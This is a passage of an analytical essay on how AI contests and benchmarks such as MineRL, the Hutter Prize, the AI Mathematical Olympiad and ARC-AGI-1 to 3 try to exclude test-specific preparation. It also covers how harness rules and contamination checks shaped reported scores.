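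The test depends on keeping later text out, which is difficult. Libraries mislabel scanned books, and a reprint of an 1890 textbook may have an introduction from 1950. Even a very low error rate can spoil the test. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, which they trained on 80 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). If one token in a million in a collection of that size came from later text, the model would read 80,000 tokens of it, the length of a short book and enough to explain general relativity.

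The people who build the system would also know the answer, which they never do with a forecast or an open problem. They could choose old books that lead toward it, word the question to hint at curved space, and run the model thousands of times until they recognized something promising. Fixing the wording and the number of attempts in advance would help. Having outsiders draw up a secret list of discoveries from the decades after the cut-off would be better still, because the builders couldn't aim at any one of them.

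The cut-off year also matters. By 1911, Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent and had predicted that gravity bends light, and mathematicians had published the geometry he would need. A model with that cut-off would start partway to general relativity. A pass would be much more impressive with a cut-off of 1904, before Einstein's first paper on relativity.

A failure would be hard to interpret in either case. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a leading model, so a system that can't derive general relativity may have had too little to learn from. Ranke-4B has only 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so its failure would be very weak evidence about what a larger model could do.

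## What can a contest enforce when entrants hand over their code?

Nobody outside a laboratory can be sure what a model trained on old books has read without repeating the training. Contest organizers can sometimes do this when entrants hand over their code, by discarding the trained network and training a new one from the same code. They can also run the code on problems the entrants have never seen, on a machine with no internet connection. Several contests have used some of these powers, but each still left entrants a way to prepare.

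### Games that arrive at run time

General Game Playing began in 2005 as a response to chess programs such as Deep Blue, whose designers had done most of the analysis in advance. Entrants have to write a program before they know what it will play. At the start of each match, the organizer's server sends the program the rules of a game in a formal language based on logic, along with a time limit for studying the rules and another for each move. For tic-tac-toe, one rule is that a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. The server leaves out the game's name, so the program can't use it to find a stored strategy.

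The organizer doesn't need anyone's code for this, because the program and the server only exchange messages. In 2007 each program played about 80 matches over four rounds, with a $10,000 prize for the winner, according to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007). That year's winner, CadiaPlayer, simulated many random continuations of a game and favored the moves that tended to lead to wins. This method needs no human advice about the particular game. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) credits the contest with reviving interest in general methods, although Genesereth founded the contest and Björnsson helped build CadiaPlayer.

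The designers still knew that every game would use the same language and have a finite number of positions, and that no game in the first contest would have hidden information. They could therefore write fast software that played this class of games and did nothing else.

Starting in 2014, General Video Game AI applied the same idea to simple arcade-style games. Entrants submit a program called a controller, and the organizers run it on hidden games. *Deceptive Games* (2018) explains that this prevents developers from tailoring the controller to a particular game. A shared description language makes new games quick to write, and *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020) counts more than 180 games.

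*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) examined the scores of 23 controllers from the 2015 contest on 49 games. Different controllers did best on different games, and none dominated. The winner therefore depends partly on which games the organizers choose, which is a reason to use many.

The original version of the contest also gave each controller a simulator of the game, so it could try out moves before making them. The simulator removes much of the difficulty a person faces in a new game, where they have to find out what each move does. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes later versions without the simulator. But in the learning version described in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020), entrants receive three games to practice on, and only the test levels are new. Chollet's objection to CoinRun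 applies here too, since developers who know the games can prepare for them.

### Training the entry again

MineRL, which ran from 2019 to 2021, had the strictest rules of these contests. The task was to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft. Players gather wood to make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and use that to mine iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds.

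The organizers wanted programs that learn this from limited experience. They supplied 60 million frames of recorded human play, although only 211 of the recordings came from the diamond task. They limited a program's own practice to 8 million frames, which is about 111 hours of play at Minecraft's normal 20 steps a second.

Limits on practice don't work if an engineer can write the answer into the program. The 2019 rules therefore required every submission to train a model and excluded any that failed to train or scored lower than its team had reported (*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, 2019). Each attempt could start in a different place in a different world, which made a fixed script of moves unreliable.

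*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) sets out stricter rules for the contest's second year. Entrants could not hand-code actions, add rewards for useful steps or process the game's data with hand-written rules, apart from combining successive frames. The organizers also disguised the data by converting each action, and every observation except the screen image, into an unlabeled list of numbers. An engineer could therefore no longer write a rule such as "if you have three planks, make a pickaxe".

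A patient entrant might still work out what the numbers meant. So in the second round the organizers changed the encoding of the actions and retrained the entries. A translation table made by hand in the first round would now be wrong, but a program that had learned from the data could learn the new encoding the same way. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) acknowledges that sponsors paid for the computing power to retrain and test the entries.

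No team obtained a diamond in 2019, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In 2021 the organizers added an easier track that allowed any method, and some of its entrants obtained one. So without the restrictions, a diamond would have been a poor sign that a program could learn from limited experience.

Retraining removes what a network has learned, but the code still reflects what its designers knew when they wrote it. The picture on the screen was still recognizably Minecraft, and everyone knew the order in which a player makes the tools. *SEIHAI* (2021), an entry in the 2020 contest, divided the task into stages, trained an agent for each and added a scheduler to switch between them. This complied with the rules, but the division came from people who understood the game. To rule out such knowledge, the organizers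 would have had to retrain the entries on a game the entrants had never heard of.

### Paying for knowledge by the byte

The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter set up in 2006, allows built-in knowledge but counts its size against the entrant. Entrants compress a fixed one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia without losing a character. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, so Hutter treats the size of the compressed text as a measure of intelligence. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the programs that pack and unpack it.

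The total in this example is close to the current record of 110,793,128 bytes, but the other numbers are invented.

| Entry | Programs (MB) | Archive (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current record | 0.4 | 110.4 | 110.8 |
| Adds 3 MB of facts, which shorten the archive by 2.5 MB | 3.4 | 107.9 | 111.3 |
| Adds 0.2 MB of grammar rules, which shorten the archive by 1.5 MB | 0.6 | 108.9 | 109.5 |
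| Moves the whole archive into the programs | 110.8 | 0 | 110.8 |

The facts take up more room than they save, so adding them makes the entry worse. The grammar rules save more room than they take up because they apply to millions of sentences. Memorizing the text gains nothing, because the memorized copy counts in full toward the entry's size. The prize is €500,000 multiplied by the fractional improvement, which must be at least 1%. The entry with the grammar rules would earn €500,000 × 1.3 / 110.8, or about €5,900.

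Counting the unpacking program's size toward the total affects real entries too. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the results from an earlier version of the contest, which used a 100-megabyte text. Between November 2006 and May 2007, Alexander Rhatushnyak cut the total by 420,545 bytes, about a sixth of it by making the unpacking program smaller. On the current text, the record fell by only 5% between 2019 and September 2024.

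This condition is easy to enforce because it requires no secrets. The committee runs the programs on its own machines, adds up the file sizes, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment before paying the prize. But the Hutter Prize's rules explicitly allow entrants to tune a program to this one file, even if it fails on every other file. Counting file sizes limits the amount of built-in knowledge much better than it limits the designer's cleverness, because a trick that exploits an oddity of the file may take only 500 bytes to write down.

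The contest also rules out most of modern AI. Programs may use no graphics chips, at most 10 gigabytes of memory and roughly 50 hours of running time. Large models could not compete even without those limits. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, take up about 75 gigabytes in the compact form that contest entrants use, nearly 700 times the size of the record entry. Even if such a model could compress each gigabyte of text to 50 megabytes less than the record program does, it would need 1,500 gigabytes of text to offset the size of its weights, and the contest supplies one gigabyte.

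The essay *hutter prize* praises how the rule handles memorization but argues that the text is too small and the limits too tight. It proposes measuring how much a system improves on the best existing predictions of future text. The contest would then not need to penalize memorized answers, though practice on similar text would still be an advantage.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets funds a contest that does admit large models, the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. It offers $5 million to the first AI to perform as well as an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist in an approved contest. Smaller prizes reward teams for progress toward that goal. The terms of the first progress prize, in 2024, required winners to publish their code, methods, data and model weights. Winning most of the money required a score of at least 47 out of 50 on two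 separate sets of problems.

The third round, which ended in 2026, used new problems, some as hard as those at the international olympiad. Every answer was a whole number that software could check. Each entry had five hours for 50 problems on a single Nvidia H100 chip and could not call on any outside model. In effect, teams could use only models whose weights were available to download and fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

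PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024) reports that 1,161 teams competed in 2024 and Numina won with 29 problems solved. NVIDIA won in 2025 with 34. The third round drew more than 4,000 teams, and the top score was 46. Nakago (2026) confirms in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that nobody reached 47, so the main prize went unclaimed.

Because the organizer controls the machine, an entry can't look up answers or call a stronger model. Entrants can still train their model on the task family, as NVIDIA did with 540,000 practice problems for its winning entry in the second round. They can also build a harness specifically for the task. Most entries in the third round had the model solve each problem several times and then took a vote among its answers.

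Luck also affected the ranking. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, submitted one unchanged system 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42, with an average of 39.3. Nakago saw the order change considerably when the final results came in, and argues that risky programs with a lower average had the better chance of winning. He estimates that if 200 teams enter such a program, about four will score 45. He partly blames the format, because an entry received the problems one at a time and had to set the time for each before seeing the next. Showing all the problems at the start would help.

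The organizers reported that gpt-oss-120b, given 20 tries at each of the 50 private problems, produced the right answer at least once on about 45 or 46 of them. With 100 tries, it did so on about 49. Failing to reach 47 therefore also doesn't mean the mathematics was beyond the models. The difficulty was recognizing the right answer among the wrong ones within five hours.

### Unknown data in an open entry

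Nitarach's system ran gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI had released it, with no further training. He tried more than 20 changes to the prompts and settings, and none reliably improved on the plain version. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the average by about eight points, roughly four times the effect of a typical change to the prompt. So most of the score came from OpenAI's model, and OpenAI has published its weights but not its training data. Even if the team publishes everything it did, outsiders won't know how many olympiad problems the model was trained on.

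MineRL avoided this by allowing training only in the contest's own environments. A mathematics contest could hardly do the same, because a network that starts from random numbers would first have to learn to read the questions. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a compromise for a contest with six olympiad-style problems and expert grading of proofs. It restricts entrants to three families of fully open models (OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus). Their developers publish the training data as well as the weights, so anyone can search the data for the test problems or count the similar ones in it.

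Unknown data can still influence a model indirectly. Nakago's team fine-tuned its model on worked solutions that other downloadable models had written. It published those solutions, but it couldn't publish the other models' training data because it didn't know what that data was. A contest for fully open models needs a rule about who or what may write the training material. Without one, a team could copy the skills of a model whose training is unknown.

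Organizers who have a model's weights can check more than its answers. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) rewrite olympiad problems as templates, for example by turning the side lengths of a triangle into variables, and use them to generate new versions. They found that such changes can mislead even leading models. Entrants in their contest predict, partly from a model's internal activity, whether a model that solved the original problem will also solve the new versions. An early baseline was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the method can't yet certify a result. But organizers can already use the rewritten problems to detect when a model's success depends on one particular set of numbers.

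### Why the leading models stay outside

None of this applies to the strongest systems, because an AI company's weights are among its most valuable secrets and even a $5 million prize is a poor reason to hand them over. Without the weights, a test can be semi-private at best. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the organization's Kaggle contests as combining hidden games with rewards for open-source solutions, but these contests don't cover the strongest systems either.

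Retraining is even less feasible. A sponsor could pay to retrain a few small Minecraft programs, but pretraining a leading model occupies a large data center for weeks or months. An organizer would also need the company's training data, which outsiders can't see. Rerunning only the last stage of training would take less computing, but the effects of any practice in the earlier stages would remain in the weights.

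The usual reply, and a good defense of the contests, is that they can still measure what open methods achieve. The top score in the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize rose from 29 in 2024 to 46 in 2026, although the problems had become harder. But the scores also reflect the contest's limit on computing power, which in the third round averaged six minutes on one chip per problem. Open models can also be run outside such limits. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, that used heavy computation to write full solutions to the 2026 olympiad problems without tools or internet access.

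Contest results also give a rough lower limit on what closed systems can do, since companies can use any published method, but they are a poor guide to the upper limit. Nitarach reports that commercial models with enough computing power had solved all 50 problems from the second contest, while the best contest entry solved 34. A forecaster who used the contest as the milestone would have learned of this ability late. A milestone limited to contest entries should therefore be defined as covering open systems under a stated computing budget, and failure to reach it should be treated as very weak evidence about closed systems.

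## What happened when the ARC Prize applied these conditions?

The ARC Prize uses the same series of benchmarks to run contests for teams that hand over their code and to score the closed models of the big AI companies. Chollet and his colleagues have tried secret puzzles, games unlike the published ones and a ban on harnesses, and each time they learned something about what the condition failed to exclude.

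### The first contests

In an ARC puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. The rule might be that the largest shape turns red and everything else stays the same. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and the solver gets two attempts at each answer. The puzzles are easy for people. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private set, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

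The first contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. It drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people had written a library of basic operations, and the winning program searched through combinations of them for one that fitted the examples. Keeping the puzzles secret prevented anyone from writing a program for a particular puzzle. But the program's designers knew what sort of puzzle to expect, and much of the insight came from their choice of operations. Programs of this kind dominated for the next three years.

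In 2024 the top contest score reached 53.5%. The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a program adjusts its network's weights on the examples in a new puzzle before answering it. The grand prize required 85%, and nobody won it.

### OpenAI's o3 and the public puzzles

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, took the ARC-AGI-1 test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the foundation's tests of the model, which included 100 semi-private puzzles. According to Chollet's summary, which Willison (2024) reproduced, o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit. A second configuration, which used 172 times as much computing, scored 87.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

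Chollet also disclosed in his summary that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training set. Critics objected that because o3 had practiced on ARC puzzles, its score was weaker evidence that it could adapt to something unfamiliar. Defenders replied that the foundation publishes the training puzzles so that test-takers can learn the format and the basic ideas behind it, and that contest teams train on them too. Each private puzzle follows its own rule, so a model couldn't solve it by memorizing the public answers.

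Exposure to the puzzles can't be the whole explanation, because they had been online since 2019 and GPT-4o could have read them too. But practicing on a puzzle with checked answers is different from reading it on the web, and OpenAI didn't publish how o3 had used the training set. The useful comparison would have been with an otherwise identical model that had never trained on ARC puzzles, but the foundation had not tested one when it announced the result.

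OpenAI had trained o3 on the same family of tasks, although o3 presumably hadn't seen the test items. Its score was strong evidence that it could work out new rules within a familiar kind of puzzle, but weaker evidence that it could do so in unfamiliar kinds. The result also did not meet Chollet's own standard of developer-aware generalization, because OpenAI knew what kind of test was coming.

o3's score of 87.5% also didn't win the grand prize, which was reserved for an efficient, open-source solution. The extra computing roughly halved the share of puzzles o3 got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

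### ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. At least two members of the public solved each of the 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles.

NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private set. The team generated artificial puzzles, trained a network with 4 billion weights on them and added test-time training. Commercial models did better with added software. For example, the company Poetiq built a harness that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and refine its answers, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

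A year later the contest was effectively over. Faisal reports that on December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on the private set. Three other teams passed 85%.

Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since the private puzzles had never been sent to outside companies' models and the winning programs can run offline. Practice on the task family is much more likely. The format had been public for seven years, and contestants are allowed to prepare for it as much as they like. One network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses different puzzles from the final ranking. That is higher than NVARC's winning score, even though NVARC's network was about 50 times larger. A good ARC-AGI-2 score therefore doesn't require a system with broad abilities.

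### A color code that nobody had supplied

By late 2025 the foundation believed that the leading commercial models had also learned a good deal of ARC material. Its main evidence was a small slip by Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer.

Each cell of an ARC grid is stored as a digit, which the puzzle software displays in a fixed color, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation sent Gemini only the digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor the color code. Gemini still wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

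A model choosing two different colors at random from ten would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits correctly, and a model that had not been trained on ARC material would have little reason to mention colors at all. The slip is therefore convincing evidence that the training data included ARC material and that the model recognized the format from the digits alone.

The slip proves much less about the scores. The color code appears in the public software, so Google could have collected it with other web text without planning to train for the benchmark. The foundation says the quotation comes from its published logs for the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the slip is not evidence that private puzzles had leaked. Knowing that 3 is green shows only that the model had been exposed to the format, and it does not help anyone solve a puzzle.

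A better experiment would be to renumber the colors, much as MineRL's organizers re-encoded the actions in their contest. If 3 stood for blue, the rules of the puzzles would be the same, and any drop in the score would show how much the model depended on the usual numbering. This test would still not detect practice that had taught the model to handle such puzzles under any numbering.

The foundation concluded that keeping the private puzzles secret was no longer enough, because they were so similar to the public ones. Its next benchmark therefore needed private tasks that were out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from any it had published.

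### The rules of March 2026

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games used to test companies' models, and 55 fully private games for the Kaggle contest.

Its official leaderboard was meant to show the public how close AI had come to human-level general intelligence, and *ARC-AGI-3* defines two kinds of overfitting that could spoil it:

- **Task-specific overfitting** happens when people who know particular public games train a system on them, or build a harness with them in mind, and then test the system on those same games.
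- **Domain-specific overfitting** happens when people prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many artificial lookalikes or by writing strategies for such games into a harness.

(Task-specific engineering, as defined at the start, includes both.)

The first kind is easy to keep off the leaderboard, because the foundation leaves out all scores on the public games. To guard against the second kind, the foundation made three rules for running the models. It gives every model the same short prompt, which explains that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with its next action. It gives the models no tools. It also uses no harness, on the principle that a future general intelligence shouldn't need help designed for the task.

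These rules govern the test, but ARC Prize has less control over what happened before it. It tries to compensate by limiting whose models it tests. Its testing policy requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month, because a company with many paying customers is supposedly under pressure to keep its model general. This should exclude a firm that builds a model only to win at ARC, but it wouldn't stop a large company from adding a million ARC-like games to an otherwise general training program.

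Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1%.

### The experiment behind the harness ban

The foundation based its ban partly on an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35.

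The foundation took this as clear evidence that a harness built around known games doesn't help with unknown ones. Its example only partly supports that conclusion. The harness didn't help on BP35, but TR87 isn't one of the three games the researchers worked from either, so unless they had seen the variant some other way, the harness did help on at least one new game.

Besides advice about games, the Duke harness gave Opus 4.6 the more general ability to write Python code that searched the record of its earlier moves. A game produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so some of the gain on TR87 may have come from better memory rather than from a strategy that people had supplied. The experiment couldn't separate the two.

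### Why the foundation changed its rule

Memory mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, and OpenAI investigated why.

A test without a harness still needs software to pass the screen to the model and the model's move to the game. OpenAI found that the foundation's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest material once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see only about 42 screens.

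OpenAI fixed both problems with two settings it already used in its own products. One retains reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarizes older material instead of dropping it.

Another team went much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema. It has the model write down each game's workings as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. That gives three scores for one model on the same 25 public games:

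| Harness used with GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| The foundation's official software | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The last figure somewhat overstates the harness's performance. The team ran every game once, then used a higher reasoning setting for Sol to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Anyone can also play the public games, so the designers could have built Schema with them in mind. The foundation wanted to keep systems like this off its official leaderboard.

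OpenAI's two settings were a harder case because the company hadn't invented them for ARC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by still ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if the company offered them to every customer and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that models would then run under different settings, but thought this was tolerable if the foundation reported the settings and the cost.

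This is a better rule than the original ban. The objection to a custom harness is that it contains people's knowledge of the test, and a general way of summarizing long conversations contains none. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best harness ideas would end up inside the companies' own products, as happened when step-by-step reasoning moved from special prompts into models such as o1. But part of the new rule is harder to check, because outsiders can see whether a setting is on sale to all customers but not why a company developed it or whether it was tuned on puzzle games.

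### Two scores for one model

By September the foundation had adopted two test conditions, and it used both on GPT-6 Astra. The first, the Standard harness, is the same plain software for every company. The model sees the game and may carry forward any notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's company designed. For Astra, the adapter returns the model's hidden reasoning to it on the next turn, in a form the foundation can't read, and compacts long conversations.

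Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The foundation now reports both scores, the first to compare models under identical conditions and the second to measure how well a model does with the setup its makers intended.

These are the main semi-private scores through December 4, 2026. The first rows predate the Provider Adapter.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
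|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Between these dates, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also quadrupled the record, to 30.2%. Journalists then compared this with OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol on the public games.

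People made the same kind of mistake after Astra's launch. OpenAI highlighted the higher of Astra's scores (EconoTimes, 2026), and many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol got that score with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness, so the improvement under matching conditions was about eightfold.

### Which score counts?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that the higher score is mostly due to the software. The strongest evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum.

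That comparison shows that the harness was very important, but the headline overstates this. OpenAI had given Sol the same two kinds of help in July, and Sol reached only 38.3%. The models played different games (public for Sol, semi-private for Astra), but the gap between their scores is very large. A good memory was of little use to Sol because, unlike Astra, it couldn't work out what was going on.

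The case for the Standard score is that it treats every company alike. The model's notes are also public, so anyone can read the replays and see what it recorded. Astra's notes were unusually compact because it used a kind of shorthand that it created for each game. For example, the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a sequence of planned moves. The foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions.

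One argument for the Provider Adapter score is that people remember their earlier thinking as they play the games. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines as similarly as it can, and a test that discards a model's reasoning after each move departs from that policy. Another argument is that companies deploy their models with these memory features switched on, so the higher score is closer to what customers get.

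For a milestone about whether AI can do something at all, the Provider Adapter score seems the fairer measure, as long as the features in it are general. For ranking companies, the Standard score is better. Whoever writes the milestone has to specify which score counts. Suppose someone had set a milestone in March of scoring 85% on the semi-private games. With provider features allowed, Astra reached it in September. With the Standard harness, nobody had reached it by December 4, when the best score was 81.2%.

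The foundation ran Astra once at each of six levels of reasoning effort, and the headline figures are the best of the six scores. Choosing the best made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. In the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and didn't always rise with effort, as the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning but 17.5% with a little. With only one run per setting, there is no way to tell how much of this variation is luck.

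A higher cost did not mean a higher score either. The Standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The Provider Adapter run scored 99.9% and cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. Human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. The foundation's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run to keep the comparison between systems affordable, and all twelve Astra runs exceeded that cap.

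### How good is 100%?

ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gave the human score as 100%, meaning that people can solve every game, not that everyone does. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If the semi-private games are about as hard, Astra with the Standard harness had already outscored the average tester.

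With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it also used fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to finish a game would still need many more moves than a person, because it would explore clumsily. That remains true of programs that try everything, but the best models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people do.

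The foundation did not take the result as proof of general intelligence, and it had said at launch that it wouldn't. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, which is seldom true of real work.

### Had the models practiced on similar games?

Neither harness restricts how a model is trained, so the question about o3's training also applies to Astra. The foundation had set out to report only systems that nobody had specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI did not discuss training on similar games in its July post about Sol, nor did ARC Prize in its September report on Astra. By contrast, Chollet had mentioned o3's training on public puzzles in the announcement.

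A company could easily have practiced for the test, because the foundation released three games in a preview in July 2025 and 25 in the public set the following March, and it publishes the software that runs them. Astra's shorthand is equally consistent with long practice on grid games and with a model that writes a lot of code and readily uses such notation. The speed of the improvement does not settle whether Astra was trained for the test, because either a general advance or a round of targeted training could have produced it within six months.

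OpenAI offered some evidence of wider skill. Sol had beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game that came out after the model's knowledge cut-off and has none of the ARC games' grids or controls. But the game is a sequel to a well-known one, and one challenge is a small sample.

The foundation checks its secret games by comparing a model's public and semi-private scores. On the earlier benchmarks, where the public puzzles were no harder than the secret ones, a model that had overfitted to the public set would score clearly better on that set. If that gap closed over time, the secret puzzles might be leaking. The method works less well for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation has described the difficulty of the two sets in opposite ways. The technical paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while the later testing policy describes the public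 games as harder than the semi-private ones and predicts higher semi-private scores. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper and not the policy.

The comparison also stops working when scores approach 100%, because they leave no room for a gap. It can't detect practice on lookalikes, because that would raise both scores together.

The foundation tries to prevent leaks by requiring every provider to agree by contract not to keep the test data, and by keeping web search off so that a model can't reveal a game to the outside world. It accepts that some games may leak anyway. It takes donations from AI companies but gives them no access to the secret sets, which avoids the arrangement that caused the trouble over FrontierMath. It can strike out results and ban a company for targeting its tests, but only if it detects the targeting.

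### The contest and the leaderboard

The Kaggle contest gives the organizers most of the control they lack over closed models, but it allows the preparation that the leaderboard is meant to exclude.

| | Kaggle contest | Official leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Games used | 55 fully private | 55 semi-private |
| Where the system runs | Offline, under the organizers' control | Usually on the company's computers |
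| What outsiders can inspect | The winners' full solutions | Replays, settings and costs |
| Preparation for ARC games | Allowed | Unwelcome, but hard to detect |
| Best score, December 2026 | 72.56% | 81.2% (Standard), 100% (Provider Adapter) |

Contestants also have far less computing power. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes Kaggle entries as having a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Those tasks seem to be the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, not the games, but contestants can't spend anything close to the hundreds of dollars per game that Astra did.

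The research group Tufa Labs won the games contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize, for a score of 100%, went unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also won the foundation's preview contest in August 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and so wasted fewer moves while it searched. In the paper track, Alexis Fox, the first author of the Duke harness work, and colleagues won first place for a method that lets a model search its complete history with code. The foundation had kept the same kind of tool off its official leaderboard in March. The award is consistent with that decision, because the foundation had always held that harnesses were useful but did not measure general intelligence.

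The 72.56% is domain-specific overfitting as *ARC-AGI-3* defines it, because the team built its system for these games. The score still gives a rough idea of how far preparation can take a system on games it hasn't been shown. In March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, a score of 70% would have been startling evidence of general ability. In December, a purpose-built system with little computing power could score 70%, so the same score from a closed model was much weaker evidence unless someone could show that its developers hadn't prepared it in the same way. The two sets of games may differ in difficulty, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

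The foundation responds by releasing a new version of the test about once a year, partly so that the important scores come from fresh tasks. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require inventing new ideas and not just applying known ones. If ARC-AGI-3 is a guide, ARC-AGI-4 may stay informative for less than a year.

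## How have forecasts and bets worded the condition, and how were they settled?

ARC Prize could rewrite a rule that worked badly, but people who write forecasting questions and bets have less freedom to do so because others have already committed themselves under the old wording. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), question 3479 on Metaculus, asked users when a single AI system would first pass four tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. About 1,700 people had made forecasts on it by October 2025. The question's early text limited preparation for two of the four tests.

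| Test | Pass mark | Limit on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the program from a person | Good enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, from a contest for chatbots | None |
| Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret | 90% | None |
| Mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020 | 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
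| Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game | Explore all 24 rooms | Less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls |

The system also had to be "unified", so a developer couldn't enter four separate programs under one name.

### Fewer than ten exams

Anthony presumably wanted to put the machine in the position of a student who has worked through a few practice exams. But the text allowed any amount of other mathematics that was arguably distinct from the SAT, so a developer could have used most of the 600,000 problems from the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

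Even this mild limit was too strict for a modern language model, because training data drawn from a large part of the public web very probably includes more than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can also rarely count how many it includes.
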